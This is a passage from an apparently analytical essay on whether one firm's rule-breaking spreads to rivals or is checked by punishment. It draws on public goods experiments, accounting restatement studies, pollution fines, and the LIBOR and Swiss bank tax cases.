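Players who knew the mix of types in their group gave 16 tokens on average when all members were cooperators, and 9.1 when one was selfish. In the draft, the researchers concluded that conditional cooperators need to know their group has no selfish members before they will cooperate fully. But only nine people were in the informed all-cooperator groups, and they had already given 13.8 tokens before learning the mix. About two-thirds of the gap between them and the uninformed cooperators existed from the start. The published version drops the claim and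 reports that the results are not sensitive to information about types.

The draft does not report exactly how much of the drop in contributions came from the selfish player and how much from the others' response. Its estimates suggest a strong response, since conditional cooperators gave about one token less for each one-token drop in the average contribution they expected from others. The earlier example with a 90 percent response shows how the split can change over time. In round two, the group of three cooperators and one free rider gives 18 tokens instead of 36. The free rider withholds half of the missing 18, and the cooperators withhold the other half. By round five, the cooperators' response accounts for about 70 percent of the gap.

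Contributions also fell in the groups made up only of conditional cooperators. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute this to people reacting more strongly to disappointment than to pleasant surprises, but the difference was small. Players cut their contribution by 0.067 tokens for each token the others gave below what they had expected, and raised it by 0.054 for each token above. Whatever the cause, cooperation can decay without a defector. If compliance in an industry slips after one firm breaks the rules, we would need to know how fast it was already slipping to judge whether that firm was to blame.

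Players in these groups saw the effects of everyone's contributions, whereas firms mostly watch their closest competitors. Boosey, in *Conditional Cooperation in Network Public Goods Experiments*, arranged six players in a circle so that each benefited only from their own contributions and those of their two neighbours. The 72 participants played four matches of 15 rounds each. In groups with a single free rider, cooperation decayed faster, but the decay spread gradually around the circle. Conditional cooperators next to a free rider soon came close to free riding themselves. A neighbour who always contributed everything could delay the decline until near the end, but couldn't get the others to contribute fully.

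Boosey classified players by their behavior in the experiment itself, so a conditional cooperator who gave up early could easily be misclassified as a free rider. That makes the results weaker evidence than those of de Oliveira and colleagues, who identified players' types beforehand. Still, if firms react similarly, a defection should affect the defector's nearest rivals first, and an industry-wide average might not show the effect for some time.

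People also seem to mind who is free riding, not just how much the project pays. *The Bad Apple Effect and Social Value Orientation in Public-Goods Dilemmas* reports two experiments. In the first, with 96 people, the researchers varied what players learned about the bad apple's contributions while controlling for the group's overall contributions. Cooperation fell both among people who mainly cared about their own payoff and among those who also cared about other people's. In the second, with 84 people, a bad apple had a greater effect than a good one, and the difference was clearer among the self-interested. One firm that sets a good example may therefore not make up for one that breaks the rules.

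### When people can punish the free rider

In the experiments above, people could respond to a free rider only by changing their own contribution. Fehr and Gächter found that people will pay to punish free riders if they can. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this result extends by varying 14 features of the game, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. It reported two sets of experiments, with 360 conditions and 7,100 participants in total. In the first set, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what people could give, and in the second, from 74 to 82 percent.

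But punishment costs money on both sides, and on average it made the groups poorer. On a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything, punishment lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first set and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second. So compliant firms could discipline a defector and still end up worse off. The effect varied widely in the second set, which repeated each condition several times. Punishment cut earnings by 44 percent in one setting and raised them by 29 percent in another. The best single predictor of its effect was whether players could communicate.

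Part of the waste comes from several people punishing the same offender. In *Constraining free-riding in public goods games*, O'Gorman, Henrich and van Vugt compared groups in which all four members could punish with groups in which only one could. The 136 students first played six rounds without punishment, then six more either without punishment or with one of the two forms of it. Players met new partners every round, so a punisher could not expect to gain from the offender's better behaviour later. Taking one unit from the offender's earnings cost the punisher a third of a unit.

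Contributions fell by about one token a round without punishment, but stayed roughly level when either one player or everyone could punish. A single punisher raised contributions by 5.5 tokens, compared with 6.2 when everyone could punish, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups with one punisher earned about 6 tokens more per player each round than groups in which everyone could punish. Both earned less than groups with no punishment, though O'Gorman and colleagues expected that to reverse in a longer game as cooperation without punishment kept falling.

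The single punishers also used their power more often, punishing at 57 percent of their opportunities, compared with 39 percent where everybody had the power. A single punisher cannot leave the job to others. This is probably the best laboratory evidence for reinforcement, which here needed only one enforcer willing to bear the cost.

### Could a violation strengthen a norm by itself?

One well-known field experiment suggested that a single violation might reinforce a norm without an enforcer. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) found that people littered less in clean public places than in dirty ones, which fits ordinary copying. But people littered least where there was a single piece of litter. According to Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2022), in *Replication of Cialdini et al., 1990, Study 3*, the original researchers thought that one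 piece in an otherwise clean place drew people's attention to the norm.

If that carried over to industries, one conspicuous defector could remind everyone else of the rule, but the finding has not held up. FORRT's replication record for *A focus theory of normative conduct* lists one replication, by Bergquist and colleagues in 2021. They confirmed that people litter less in clean places, but their result for the single piece of litter was the opposite of the original. Without the original single-piece result, the littering studies mostly support erosion.

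In a field study described in the magazine The Psychologist, city residents sometimes confronted a person who littered in front of them, but they seldom did so in places that were already run-down. This gives some reason to act quickly against the first rule-breaker, while others still expect people to follow the rule.

Another much-cited study, *Contagion and differentiation in unethical behavior* (2009) by Gino, Ayal and Ariely, examined whom people copy. The researchers had an actor cheat openly by finishing a task impossibly fast and leaving with the maximum reward. They reported that participants cheated more if the actor belonged to their own group, and less if the actor was an outsider. On Many Co-Authors (2023), a website that records who handled the data in Gino's papers, Ayal and Ariely state that they never had the raw data and that none is available to reproduce the results. Data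 Colada, a blog that investigates suspect research, has reported evidence of fraud in four other papers co-written by Gino. Retraction Watch (2026) counts two retractions for Ariely, one for a paper written with Gino.

The 2009 result shouldn't count as evidence, though none of this proves it false. Ayal says that later work by Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall (2022) found a similar difference between insiders and outsiders. It is still plausible that a firm would sooner copy a respected peer than a company it regards as a rogue, but the claim needs better support than the 2009 paper.

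### Are firms like the people in these experiments?

A player who keeps every token in a public goods game breaks no rule, so the closest real case is a firm that declines to join a voluntary pledge. The comparison is much weaker for a licence condition, because a firm that copies the defector could lose its right to operate. The free rider in the laboratory also takes no customers from anyone. These experiments therefore test how people react to unfairness without competition, and a firm that is losing business to the defector has an additional reason to copy it.

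Larger stakes could change people's behaviour too. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022), people played eight versions of a two-player dilemma in which the second player responds to the first player's move. Among 138 people online, the share who cooperated if and only if the other player did ranged from 27 to 48 percent, depending on the payoffs. The range was almost the same among 152 students in Nottingham. In both samples, more than 70 percent changed their strategy at least once.

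Conditional cooperation was more common when the second player had less to gain from defecting, and when defecting would hurt the first player more. A later version of the paper concludes that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait". A firm that has complied with a cheap safety rule for years may therefore not comply with an expensive one, even if every competitor does. For the same reason, the laboratory figure of 50 percent is not an estimate of the share of firms that would follow a defector.

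Boards and lawyers probably make firms behave less like the Zurich students. In several other games, groups that decided together came closer than individuals to the prediction that players act selfishly. A board may be less inclined than a single manager to abandon a rule out of resentment, but also less inclined to keep one that no longer benefits the firm. Lawyers can point out that a competitor's breach is no defence. But neither boards nor lawyers fully control the staff. Dimmock and Gerken (2018) report in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* that even honest employees become more likely to commit misconduct when they work alongside a dishonest one. A firm's compliance could therefore slip without any decision by its leaders.

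The regulator is the closest equivalent to O'Gorman's single punisher, but punishing was easier in the experiment. Punishers saw exactly what each player had contributed, acted within the same round, and faced no appeal. A regulator may need years to establish a breach, and compliant firms have to decide what to do in the meantime.

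## Does misconduct spread from firm to firm, or does punishment stop it?

Accounting records let researchers follow thousands of real companies before and after a competitor's misconduct becomes public. A company that finds errors in its published accounts issues a corrected version, or *restatement*, and usually says which periods the errors affected. Many restatements reveal *earnings management*, in which managers manipulate the accounts to show the profit they want. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor, gave Columbia Magazine two examples: declaring revenue from a multi-year contract a year early, and failing to write down old, unsold stock.

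### Do companies copy a competitor's false accounts?

Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management*, examined whether companies were more likely to start manipulating their accounts after another company in the same industry or metropolitan area announced a restatement. They studied 2,376 companies that announced restatements between 1997 and 2008, leaving out restatements that raised past profits.

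Kedia and colleagues dated the start of each manipulation to the first day of the period that the company later had to correct. The announcement came 2.6 years later on average. This gap helps to separate copying from a common cause. Suppose company X starts inflating its profits in January 2000 and admits it in August 2002. If company Y starts in 2001, it can't be reacting to the announcement. It may be under the same economic pressure as X, or it may have learned the method privately, through a shared auditor or director. If Y starts in early 2003, its managers could be copying what they read in the news. Kedia and colleagues counted only manipulations that began after an announcement as contagion, and used the earlier ones to control for shared pressure.

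For each company and year, the researchers calculated the share of the industry that had announced a restatement in the previous twelve months. This share was zero at the 25th percentile and 2.7 percent at the 75th. Moving from the lower figure to the higher one raised a company's chance of starting to manipulate its accounts by 15 percent in 1997–99 and by 11 percent in 2000–02. Companies started manipulating in only 2.4 percent of the 57,288 firm-years (one company observed for one year) in the data, so the effect amounts to about three extra companies per thousand each year.

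In the American Accounting Association's *Painful though they are, company restatements spur similar misreporting by others*, Kevin Koh cited America Service Group, a healthcare provider that corrected almost $2.5 million of manipulation over five years. Within two and a half months, three companies in the same industry had begun to manage their earnings, judging by the dates in their later restatements. Koh accepted that the link could be a coincidence among a few firms, but thought this very unlikely across the whole sample.

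Companies also seemed to copy the method. After a restatement about revenue, others in the industry were more likely to start manipulating revenue. The same was true for expenses, and for assets and inventory. The pattern was stronger when the restating company was large or had announced the correction in a press release, but it was absent after the most severe 25% of restatements. Kedia and colleagues compare this to how people may speed after seeing others speed, but wouldn't commit murder after witnessing one.

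The most important finding here is that Kedia and colleagues saw no contagion where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had acted against the restating company, or where shareholders had filed class-action lawsuits. We would expect this if companies learn the consequences of misconduct from what happens to the defector. However, the SEC acted in few cases (19 of the 110 restatements in 2001, for instance), so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

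They also report that contagion within industries disappeared in 2003–05, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts, and came back in 2006–08 as the "sting" of the law wore off, but their estimates hardly support this. When a further 1 percent of an industry had restated, a company's chance of starting rose by 0.13 percentage points in 1997–99, 0.10 in 2000–02, 0.09 in 2003–05 and 0.08 in 2006–08. The effect was therefore slightly larger in 2003–05 than in 2006–08, and it fell short of statistical significance only because the estimate was less precise.

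Kedia and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that some common cause drove whole industries to manipulate their accounts. They controlled for how highly investors valued each industry and how concentrated it was. They also found a similar pattern among companies in the same metropolitan area, which mostly belong to different industries. Finally, they argued that a common cause would not produce contagion after some restatements but not after others in the same industry.

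### The same data, with better measurement

Lewis-Western, Seidel and Wilkins (2026), in *Do Cohort Restatements Generate Contagion?*, reproduced the 2015 result but found that it depends on how the key variables are measured. When they reduced the measurement error, the evidence strongly favoured a different explanation, in which companies in the same industry or area manipulate their accounts at the same time as the restating company. After the restatement, these companies report *less* aggressively.

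Lewis-Western and colleagues then tried several other measures of earnings management and found either no contagion or more cautious accounting. The shift towards caution was clearest among companies that had used accruals liberally. Accruals are income or costs that a company records before or after the cash changes hands. They require judgement, so managers can use them to make results look better. Researchers find them useful because they can be calculated for any company with published accounts, including one that has never been caught manipulating its earnings.

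The 2015 result depends entirely on the order of events. There are at least three ways to get that order wrong, and a mistake could make contagion look like its opposite.

One problem is that a restatement may give the wrong starting date for the misconduct. Restatements correct whole accounting periods, and a company may not admit to everything. If it began manipulating its accounts in October but corrected them only from January, it will appear to have copied any competitor that restated in November. Kedia and colleagues recognised this problem but doubted that a company would admit to only part of its misconduct and risk a second scandal later. They added that if some companies had done so, the results would be about why companies continue manipulating their accounts rather than whether they copy others.

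The control for shared pressure may also be too narrow. It counts only competitors that began manipulating within the past year and had not yet announced it, although the average company took 2.6 years to announce. Suppose falling profits push ten companies into manipulation, one every four months from January 2000, and each restates 31 months after it starts. The first restates in August 2002. The ninth starts in September 2002 and the tenth in January 2003, so both look like followers, although no company copied another. When the ninth starts, seven others are still manipulating in secret, but the control counts only three of them.

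Finally, the study could include only manipulators that eventually got caught. Nicole Thorne Jenkins, another accounting researcher, explained in Washington University in St. Louis' *Restating earnings hurts the company itself, and its peers* that auditors who learn of a restatement look closely at the books of all their similar clients. A company that starts cheating soon after a competitor's restatement may therefore be more likely to get caught than one in an industry without a recent restatement, and this alone could make it look as if companies were copying their competitors. Kedia and colleagues replied to a version of this objection, arguing that companies would see that a particular trick had become easier to detect and would stop using it.

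Extra attention from auditors would also help explain why accounts became more cautious, and so would the reaction of investors. Cristi Gleason, Jenkins and W. Bruce Johnson found in *The Contagion Effects of Accounting Restatements* (2008) that a restatement lowers the share prices of other companies in the industry, especially those with high accruals. The average fall was 1.82 percent over 21 days, according to Washington University in St. Louis. Investors seem to suspect that the other companies have been doing the same thing, and Lewis-Western and colleagues' evidence suggests they are often right. This gives a company with liberal accounts good reason to make them more cautious. That would be reinforcement through collective reputation, which needs no action from the regulator.

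Kedia and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Unless they produce a good one, the 2015 study shouldn't count as evidence that misconduct spreads between companies, because Lewis-Western and colleagues reproduced its result and then found what it depended on. The finding about the SEC is also much weaker, because if there was no contagion, its absence after SEC action does not show that the SEC stopped anything.

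### What do other paper mills do after a fine?

Only studies that look at punishment directly can provide evidence that it affects unpunished firms. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities, most of them state agencies. They examined whether each mill exceeded its permitted discharge of two common pollutants, solid particles and organic waste that uses up the oxygen in a river, in each month from 1990 to 1996.

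The mills had to report their own discharges every month, so Shimshack and Ward could see violations whether or not an inspector had visited. This is a great advantage over restatements, which reveal only the companies that get caught. Employees who falsify reports risk prison, which discourages lying. Mills might still lie more when they fear a fine, but after a fine they reported about the same rate of compliance in months with an inspector present as in months without one.

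Shimshack and Ward estimated how likely each mill was to break its limits depending on whether the authority had fined any mill in the past year, and whether it had fined that mill. They accounted for differences between states, years, seasons and types of mill, and for each mill's usual record. They then calculated what the violation rate would have been without each fine that an authority had imposed.

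On average, a fine reduced the statewide probability of a violation by about 64 percent in the following year and by 27 percent the year after. The first-year reduction ranged from 31 to 75 percent. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal orders and notices of noncompliance had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection did much less than an additional fine. The size of the fine had a modest effect, with a 1 percent larger fine reducing violations by 0.11 percent.

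In a typical month, slightly over 2 percent of mills were in violation. At that rate, a state with 20 mills would have about five violations a year. A fine would cut that to about two in the first year, and the number would rise to three or four in the second. This fading effect suggests that mills keep revising their view of the regulator and give more weight to recent events.

These results can be reconciled with the survey by Thornton and colleagues, in which only 10 to 20 percent of facilities had responded to the penalty they were asked about. Most mills were already within their limits in any given month, and just under half of the 217 broke them at any point in the study. The statewide violation rate could therefore fall by two-thirds even if only the few mills close to a violation changed their behaviour. Thornton and colleagues also asked about a prominent national case, whereas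 these mills were reacting to a fine from their own regulator.

The 64 percent figure is uncertain, because only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any fines for these pollutants, and they did not time them at random. An authority that starts to fine mills may be getting stricter in other ways, and the estimate would then include the effect of those changes too. Authorities also tend to fine mills after a run of violations, which might have ended anyway. This second problem is probably small, because an unusually bad month made further violations at the same mill more likely for only about three months, and the effect of a fine lasted much longer.

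### When do firms ignore someone else's punishment?

D'Acunto, Weber and Xie (2022), in *Punish One, Teach A Hundred*, dealt with the timing problem by comparing firms that received the same news. They studied listed Chinese companies that had guaranteed bank loans to private affiliates. Such a guarantee can be a way to take money from small shareholders. If the affiliate defaults, the listed company pays and all its shareholders lose, while the controlling shareholder has already profited from the affiliate's business.

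Chinese regulators judged some of these guarantees fraudulent and punished companies for them. D'Acunto and colleagues studied the first punishment of a state-owned company in each prefecture (an administrative area below the province). They followed three groups of unpunished companies: state-owned companies in the same prefecture, private companies in the same prefecture, and state-owned companies elsewhere. A local recession would affect both local groups, and a national change in how state-owned companies are treated would affect both state-owned groups.

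Only the local state-owned companies reacted much. They cut their loan guarantees more than the others did, by a difference of 2.4 percent of total assets, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the chief executive was within two years of compulsory retirement and so had less career left to lose. It was stronger when the chief executive had arrived recently and could blame the existing guarantees on a predecessor. It was also stronger when the punishment caused a larger fall in the offender's share price.

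The figures include legal guarantees as well as fraudulent ones, so a cut in guarantees does not necessarily mean better compliance. Some of these companies may have given up legitimate business to be safe. But their private affiliates ended up with less debt from outside lenders, so the companies probably had not just switched to a more hidden way of supporting them.

D'Acunto and colleagues believe that punishment makes a stronger impression when it falls on a company similar to one's own, even if everyone has the same information. A simpler explanation is that the first punishment of a local state-owned company shows that the local government can't or won't protect the companies it owns. This matters to its other companies but not to private firms, which had less protection to begin with. D'Acunto and colleagues also considered the possibility that local politicians had told the companies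 to cut back, but the effect was similar whether or not politicians visited local firms often.

On either explanation, a company may take little notice when regulators punish a different kind of firm. The private companies barely reacted, even though they were in the same prefecture and regulators had punished private companies for the same offence. The paper mills that responded to a fine may have reacted so strongly because they were large plants in the same industry and under the same regulator as the offender. The Management Science version of *Punish One, Teach a Hundred* defines similar companies by location alone, but the 2022 version also found a stronger reaction among state-owned companies in the offender's industry.

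Punishing one company can apparently also increase misconduct at others. In *Punish one, teach a hundred?*, Chu and Fang (2020) studied innocent Chinese companies that shared an executive with a punished company, where that executive was punished too. False reporting fell at the punished companies but rose at the innocent ones.

### Misconduct among colleagues

People can also carry misconduct between firms when they change jobs. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) describes the case of Stratton Oakmont, an American investment firm notorious for fraud. After it was expelled from the industry, many of its advisers found jobs elsewhere, and some of their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds.

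A story like this cannot show who influenced whom, because a firm willing to hire advisers from Stratton Oakmont may already have had low standards. William Gerken told the University of Kentucky that the difficulty is to separate contagion from "birds of a feather", the tendency of similar people to choose to work together. The researchers therefore studied mergers of financial advisory firms. A merger gives advisers new colleagues they did not choose, and only some branches receive colleagues with a record of misconduct.

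The later journal version of *Is Fraud Contagious?* compares advisers in different branches of the same firm going through the same merger. A change across the whole firm, such as a new pay scheme or weaker supervision from head office, would affect all of these branches, so it could not explain a difference between them. Advisers were more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a record of it. Good conduct seems to spread only weakly. In a summary for the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers write that honest employees rarely improve dishonest ones. Similarly, in the laboratory, one person setting a good example had less effect than one setting a bad example.

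### Which finding is the firmest?

The merger study is the best evidence of cause and effect, because the advisers did not pick their new colleagues and it compares branches of the same firm. But colleagues share an office and can teach each other how to cheat, which competitors rarely do. The study is good evidence that misconduct spreads between people, and that a compliant firm should be careful about hiring from a defector. It provides little evidence about whether the firm's leaders would lower their standards in response to a defection.

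The best-supported finding is that punishing one firm can make similar firms more careful. Shimshack and Ward measured compliance better, because they could see every reported violation, while D'Acunto and colleagues had better comparison groups. The two studies have different weaknesses and cover different offences in very different political systems, so it would be surprising if both were wrong about the direction of the effect. Its size is much less certain, and Chu and Fang's result gives reason to doubt that the effect is universal.

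Neither study measured what happens when a regulator knows about a breach and does nothing. Shimshack and Ward assumed that unpunished violations could lower a mill's estimate of the risk of being punished, but they estimated only the effects of fines and other enforcement. Few of the violations in their data led to any sanction, so one more unpunished violation probably reduced compliance much less than a fine increased it.

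## What did other banks do when rivals broke the rules?

Regulators' settlements sometimes quote internal emails and recorded phone calls that show what managers were thinking, which statistics on thousands of firms rarely do. The evidence differs across three banking cases. When banks reported false interest rates for the LIBOR benchmark, at least one competitor lowered its own figures to match, which is an example of erosion. After American prosecutors punished UBS for hiding clients' money, at least one rival tried to win those clients, but most of the evidence points to eventual reinforcement. The penalties for unrecorded messages on Wall Street look like evidence of contagion, but they probably show neither erosion nor reinforcement.

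### The bank that tried not to stand out

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders used it to set the interest on mortgages, business loans and swaps, which are contracts to exchange interest payments. The CFTC (2012), the American derivatives regulator, cited an estimate that swaps with a face value of about $350 trillion were tied to LIBOR.

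The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), the British regulator's case against Barclays, explains how the rate was calculated from the banks' own estimates. Each day, the 16 banks on the dollar panel stated the rate at which they could borrow just before 11 a.m. Thomson Reuters, acting for the British Bankers' Association, discarded the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight. Under the association's definition, a bank could consider only its borrowing costs and was not allowed to adjust its figure to suit its trading positions or its reputation.

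Anyone with a market data service could also see each bank's figure. A high figure suggested that other banks were nervous about lending to that bank.

An honest bank could do little to correct the benchmark. Suppose the true cost of borrowing is 5.5 percent, but 15 banks report 5.1. If the sixteenth reports 5.5, its figure is discarded as one of the four highest, and LIBOR is still 5.1. Up to four banks could report honestly without changing the rate, and they would look weak for doing so. A fifth would raise it only to 5.15.

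This became a serious problem in August 2007, when banks grew reluctant to lend to each other for more than a few weeks. The CFTC (2012) found that UBS managers told staff that month to "err on the low side" of the panel to protect the bank's reputation. UBS's dollar figures immediately moved into the lowest quarter of the panel and stayed there for a sustained period, even as the bank reported losses and suffered a credit downgrade.

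Staff at Barclays could see that rivals' figures were low, but not why. On 28 August, one of the bank's submitters (the employees who decided what to report) called those figures "unrealistically low" in an email. He thought Barclays would have to pay at least 5.55 percent to borrow dollars for three months, and he had reported 5.58.

Six days later, Bloomberg pointed out that Barclays' three-month figures in pounds, euros and dollars were the highest on the panel, and asked what was going on at the bank. Barclays had also just borrowed twice from the Bank of England's emergency facility. Senior management worried about the publicity, and managers below them told the submitters to bring the figures down. By 4 September, a submitter was reporting rates below those he saw in the market and complaining of "internal political" pressure not to go higher.

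The CFTC (2012) order against Barclays describes general guidance to stay within ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) of the other banks. Managers told staff to set the bank's figure by what its competitors were reporting, which is unusually direct evidence of matching.

On 29 November, Barclays's submitter wanted to report 5.50 percent for one-month dollars. That would have been 20 basis points above the next highest bank, and a manager predicted an outcry. Barclays reported 5.30, the same as another bank, although the offer it saw in the market was 5.60. The false figure made Barclays look healthier, but it was still among the four highest, so it probably did not change LIBOR that day.

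In March 2008, after the near-collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns, a manager went further and told the submitters to report what everyone else was reporting:

| Dollar loans for | Friday 14 March | Monday 17 March |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.78%, one bank higher | 2.55%, eight banks higher |
| Six months | 2.70%, highest on the panel | 2.37%, five banks higher |
| Twelve months | 2.63%, highest on the panel | 2.17%, seven banks higher |

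Market rates may also have moved over the weekend, so the falls don't measure how false the new figures were. The change in rank matters more. All three figures were in the discarded top four on Friday, but on Monday they were among the eight that Thomson Reuters averaged, so by matching its rivals Barclays had begun to affect the benchmark.

### Complaining about rivals while copying them

Barclays also reported its competitors. On 29 November 2007, a manager in its treasury called the British Bankers' Association, urged it to be heavy-handed with offending banks, and suggested removing them from the panel. He admitted that Barclays' figures were also too low, but Barclays did not disclose that managers had ordered this.

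A few days later, a submitter warned his manager that Barclays and the rest of the panel were contributing "patently false rates". He had reported 5.30 percent that day while Barclays was offering to pay 5.40 percent. Barclays' compliance department then called the Financial Services Authority and expressed a vague concern about other banks, but described Barclays' own figures as reasonable. According to the compliance officer's internal account, the regulator thought the approach sensible in the circumstances.

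A firm usually either reports a rival that breaks the rules or copies it. Barclays did both, and the copying weakened its report to the regulator. Its best evidence was the gap between what it paid and what it said it paid, which it could not disclose without incriminating itself.

On 17 April 2008, a day after the Wall Street Journal questioned the banks' LIBOR figures, a Barclays manager told the Financial Services Authority that the bank had put its head above the parapet the year before, "got it shot off, and put it back down again". He called the bank "clean in principle". The regulator later concluded in *FSA publishes its Internal Audit Report* that its staff should have considered the likelihood that banks were reporting falsely low rates. The staff had been preoccupied with the financial crisis, and contributing to LIBOR was not a regulated activity.

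The British Bankers' Association reviewed the system that summer. The manager who replied for Barclays had been telling submitters to lower their figures, but his reply did not mention this. In August, the association kept the existing process and announced that all the banks were confident in their submissions. It also published guidance requiring each bank's figure to reflect its own view of its costs.

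The new guidance made little difference at Barclays. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, managers again asked for lower figures. In October, the senior dollar submitter told his supervisor that he would "reluctantly, gradually and artificially" bring his figures into line with the other banks' and would not be posting honest prices.

Later that month, the Bank of England spoke with a senior person at Barclays about how outsiders saw Barclays' figures. It did not tell Barclays to lower them, but by the time the message reached the submitters, they believed it had. One submitter wrote that he would comply even though doing so broke the association's rules. A compliance officer objected by email but did not follow up. For a few days, the submitters thought the authorities had ordered them to break the rule, which is a stronger reason to break it than a regulator's silence.

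Barclays continued to take press coverage into account in its submissions until May 2009. On 27 June 2012, the British regulator fined it £59.5 million, the CFTC fined it $200 million and the US Justice Department collected another $160 million. The penalties covered both its low submissions and false submissions made for trading profit. They came nearly five years after the market punished Barclays for high submissions in September 2007.

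### Did rivals really cause it?

Barclays was already breaking the rules before August 2007. From January 2005, its traders regularly asked submitters to move LIBOR or its euro equivalent up or down to benefit their trades, and the submitters often agreed. These breaches were unrelated to any concern about standing out from the other banks on the panel. Barclays belonged to the compliant majority, if at all, only on the narrower issue of whether banks hid their borrowing costs.

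The crisis also gave every bank a reason to lower its figures, since each wanted to look stronger than it was, and UBS seems to have lowered its figures for that reason alone. Barclays might have lowered its figures slightly even if its competitors had been honest. But if they had reported rates as high as its own, Barclays would not have stood out, and it could have followed the instruction to stay close to them without lying.

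Barclays was right about some of its competitors. The CFTC later found that HBOS and Citibank, as well as UBS, had made false dollar submissions. However, lending had almost stopped, so honest banks could have disagreed about the rate, and a low submission did not prove that a rival was lying.

Barclays lowered its Libor submissions only part of the way toward its rivals'. From September 2007 to the end of 2008, its three-month dollar submission was still among the four highest, or tied with one of them, 89 percent of the time. After the Wall Street Journal's April 2008 article, UBS managers ordered submissions in "the middle of the pack" instead of at the bottom. UBS stayed there almost every day from June until at least the middle of 2009, even after receiving more than $125 billion in support from the Swiss and American authorities. Press coverage had made it risky to be at either end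 of the range, so both banks moved closer to their competitors to avoid attention.

### Where did UBS's secret clients go?

In the Swiss case, the first large bank to break the rules had to stop, and its rivals could take over the business it gave up. Employees of UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, had helped American clients hide accounts from the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service. By mid-2008 the investigation into UBS was public, and the bank had stopped servicing these undeclared accounts.

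In February 2009, UBS signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but recommend dropping it if the bank keeps its promises. According to the Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, UBS agreed to pay $780 million and give the American government the names of some clients. This hurt the whole industry, because these clients had been paying for secrecy.

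Many of the clients still wanted to hide their money, and Wegelin, a private bank founded in 1741, set out to attract them. Its employees told American clients that it had a long tradition of secrecy and was less vulnerable to American pressure because, unlike UBS, it had no offices outside Switzerland. Senior management approved the effort, and Wegelin opened dozens of new undeclared accounts in 2008 and 2009.

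The Department of Justice's *Swiss Bank Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court To Conspiracy* quotes the chief prosecutor in Manhattan as saying that Wegelin filled a void left when other Swiss banks stopped offering hidden accounts under American pressure. If that is right, the investigation of UBS made these accounts riskier for every bank, but each bank that stopped offering them left more clients for the rest. In the earlier one-year calculation, this increases the business a firm can win by breaking the rule. Wegelin apparently thought it was still unlikely to be penalized because it was a different kind of bank.

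Having no American branch did not protect Wegelin, because it used the American banking system through an account at UBS in Stamford, Connecticut. In April 2012 the United States took more than $16.2 million from that account. Wegelin pleaded guilty in January 2013, the first foreign bank to do so on American tax charges, and agreed to pay about $58 million more.

However, Wegelin admitted helping Americans evade tax from about 2002, before UBS got into trouble. Its pursuit of UBS's clients therefore shows an existing offender expanding rather than a law-abiding bank deciding to copy one.

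### A penalty that rose with the date

In August 2013, the Justice Department offered the remaining Swiss banks a way to settle, set out in its *Joint Statement* with the Swiss government. The offer excluded banks already under criminal investigation. Any other bank with reason to believe it had broken American tax law could ask for a non-prosecution agreement. In return, it had to pay a penalty, describe how the business had worked and help American authorities request account information. It also had to close the accounts of Americans who refused to comply with reporting rules.

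The penalty was a percentage of the highest combined value that the bank's undeclared American accounts had reached, and the rate depended on when they were opened. Consider a bank with three groups of accounts:

| Accounts | Highest combined value | Rate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already open on 1 August 2008 | $100 million | 20% | $20 million |
| Opened between then and 28 February 2009 | $20 million | 30% | $6 million |
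| Opened later | $40 million | 50% | $20 million |
| Total | $160 million | | $46 million |

The newest accounts make up a quarter of the money but about 43 percent of the penalty. The Department of Justice said it held banks more responsible for secret accounts opened after its investigation became public. A bank that accepted a client leaving UBS in March 2009 would have struggled to claim it didn't know the risk.

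Banks could reduce their penalties by getting clients to disclose their accounts. If the bank told its clients about the tax authority's voluntary disclosure programme and the owners of $20 million in the newest accounts then used it, the penalty would fall by $10 million to $36 million. The same amount disclosed from the oldest accounts would save only $4 million. The bank therefore had the most to gain from persuading its newest clients to disclose.

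The penalties were also far larger than the profits. Wegelin forfeited $15.8 million in gross fees from undeclared accounts, about 1.3 percent of the accounts' peak value of $1.2 billion. At that ratio, the $40 million in new accounts would have brought in about half a million dollars in fees, against a $20 million penalty. Wegelin paid far less than it would have under the programme, where even the lowest rate on $1.2 billion comes to $240 million before any reductions, but it was criminally convicted, which banks in the programme avoided.

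The rates could not have deterred anyone from taking UBS's clients in 2009, because the department announced them more than four years later. At most, banks could have learned from them that in a future case they might pay more for an offence committed after a competitor was exposed than for an older one.

Another condition probably did more to make banks join. Each had to give details of other banks that had transferred money into its secret accounts or accepted money when those accounts closed. A transfer leaves records at both banks, so every bank that joined made it harder for the others to stay hidden. Each confession therefore raised the risk for the remaining banks, whereas in the threshold model each additional offender lowers the risk for the rest.

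According to TaxConnections' *106 Swiss Banks Seek Non-Prosecution From US Justice Department*, 106 Swiss banks applied for non-prosecution. The Department of Justice (2020) reports that 80 of them signed non-prosecution agreements between March 2015 and January 2016 and paid more than $1.36 billion in total, or about $17 million each on average. Four banks and a cooperative qualified for a letter meant for banks that had not committed the offences those agreements covered.

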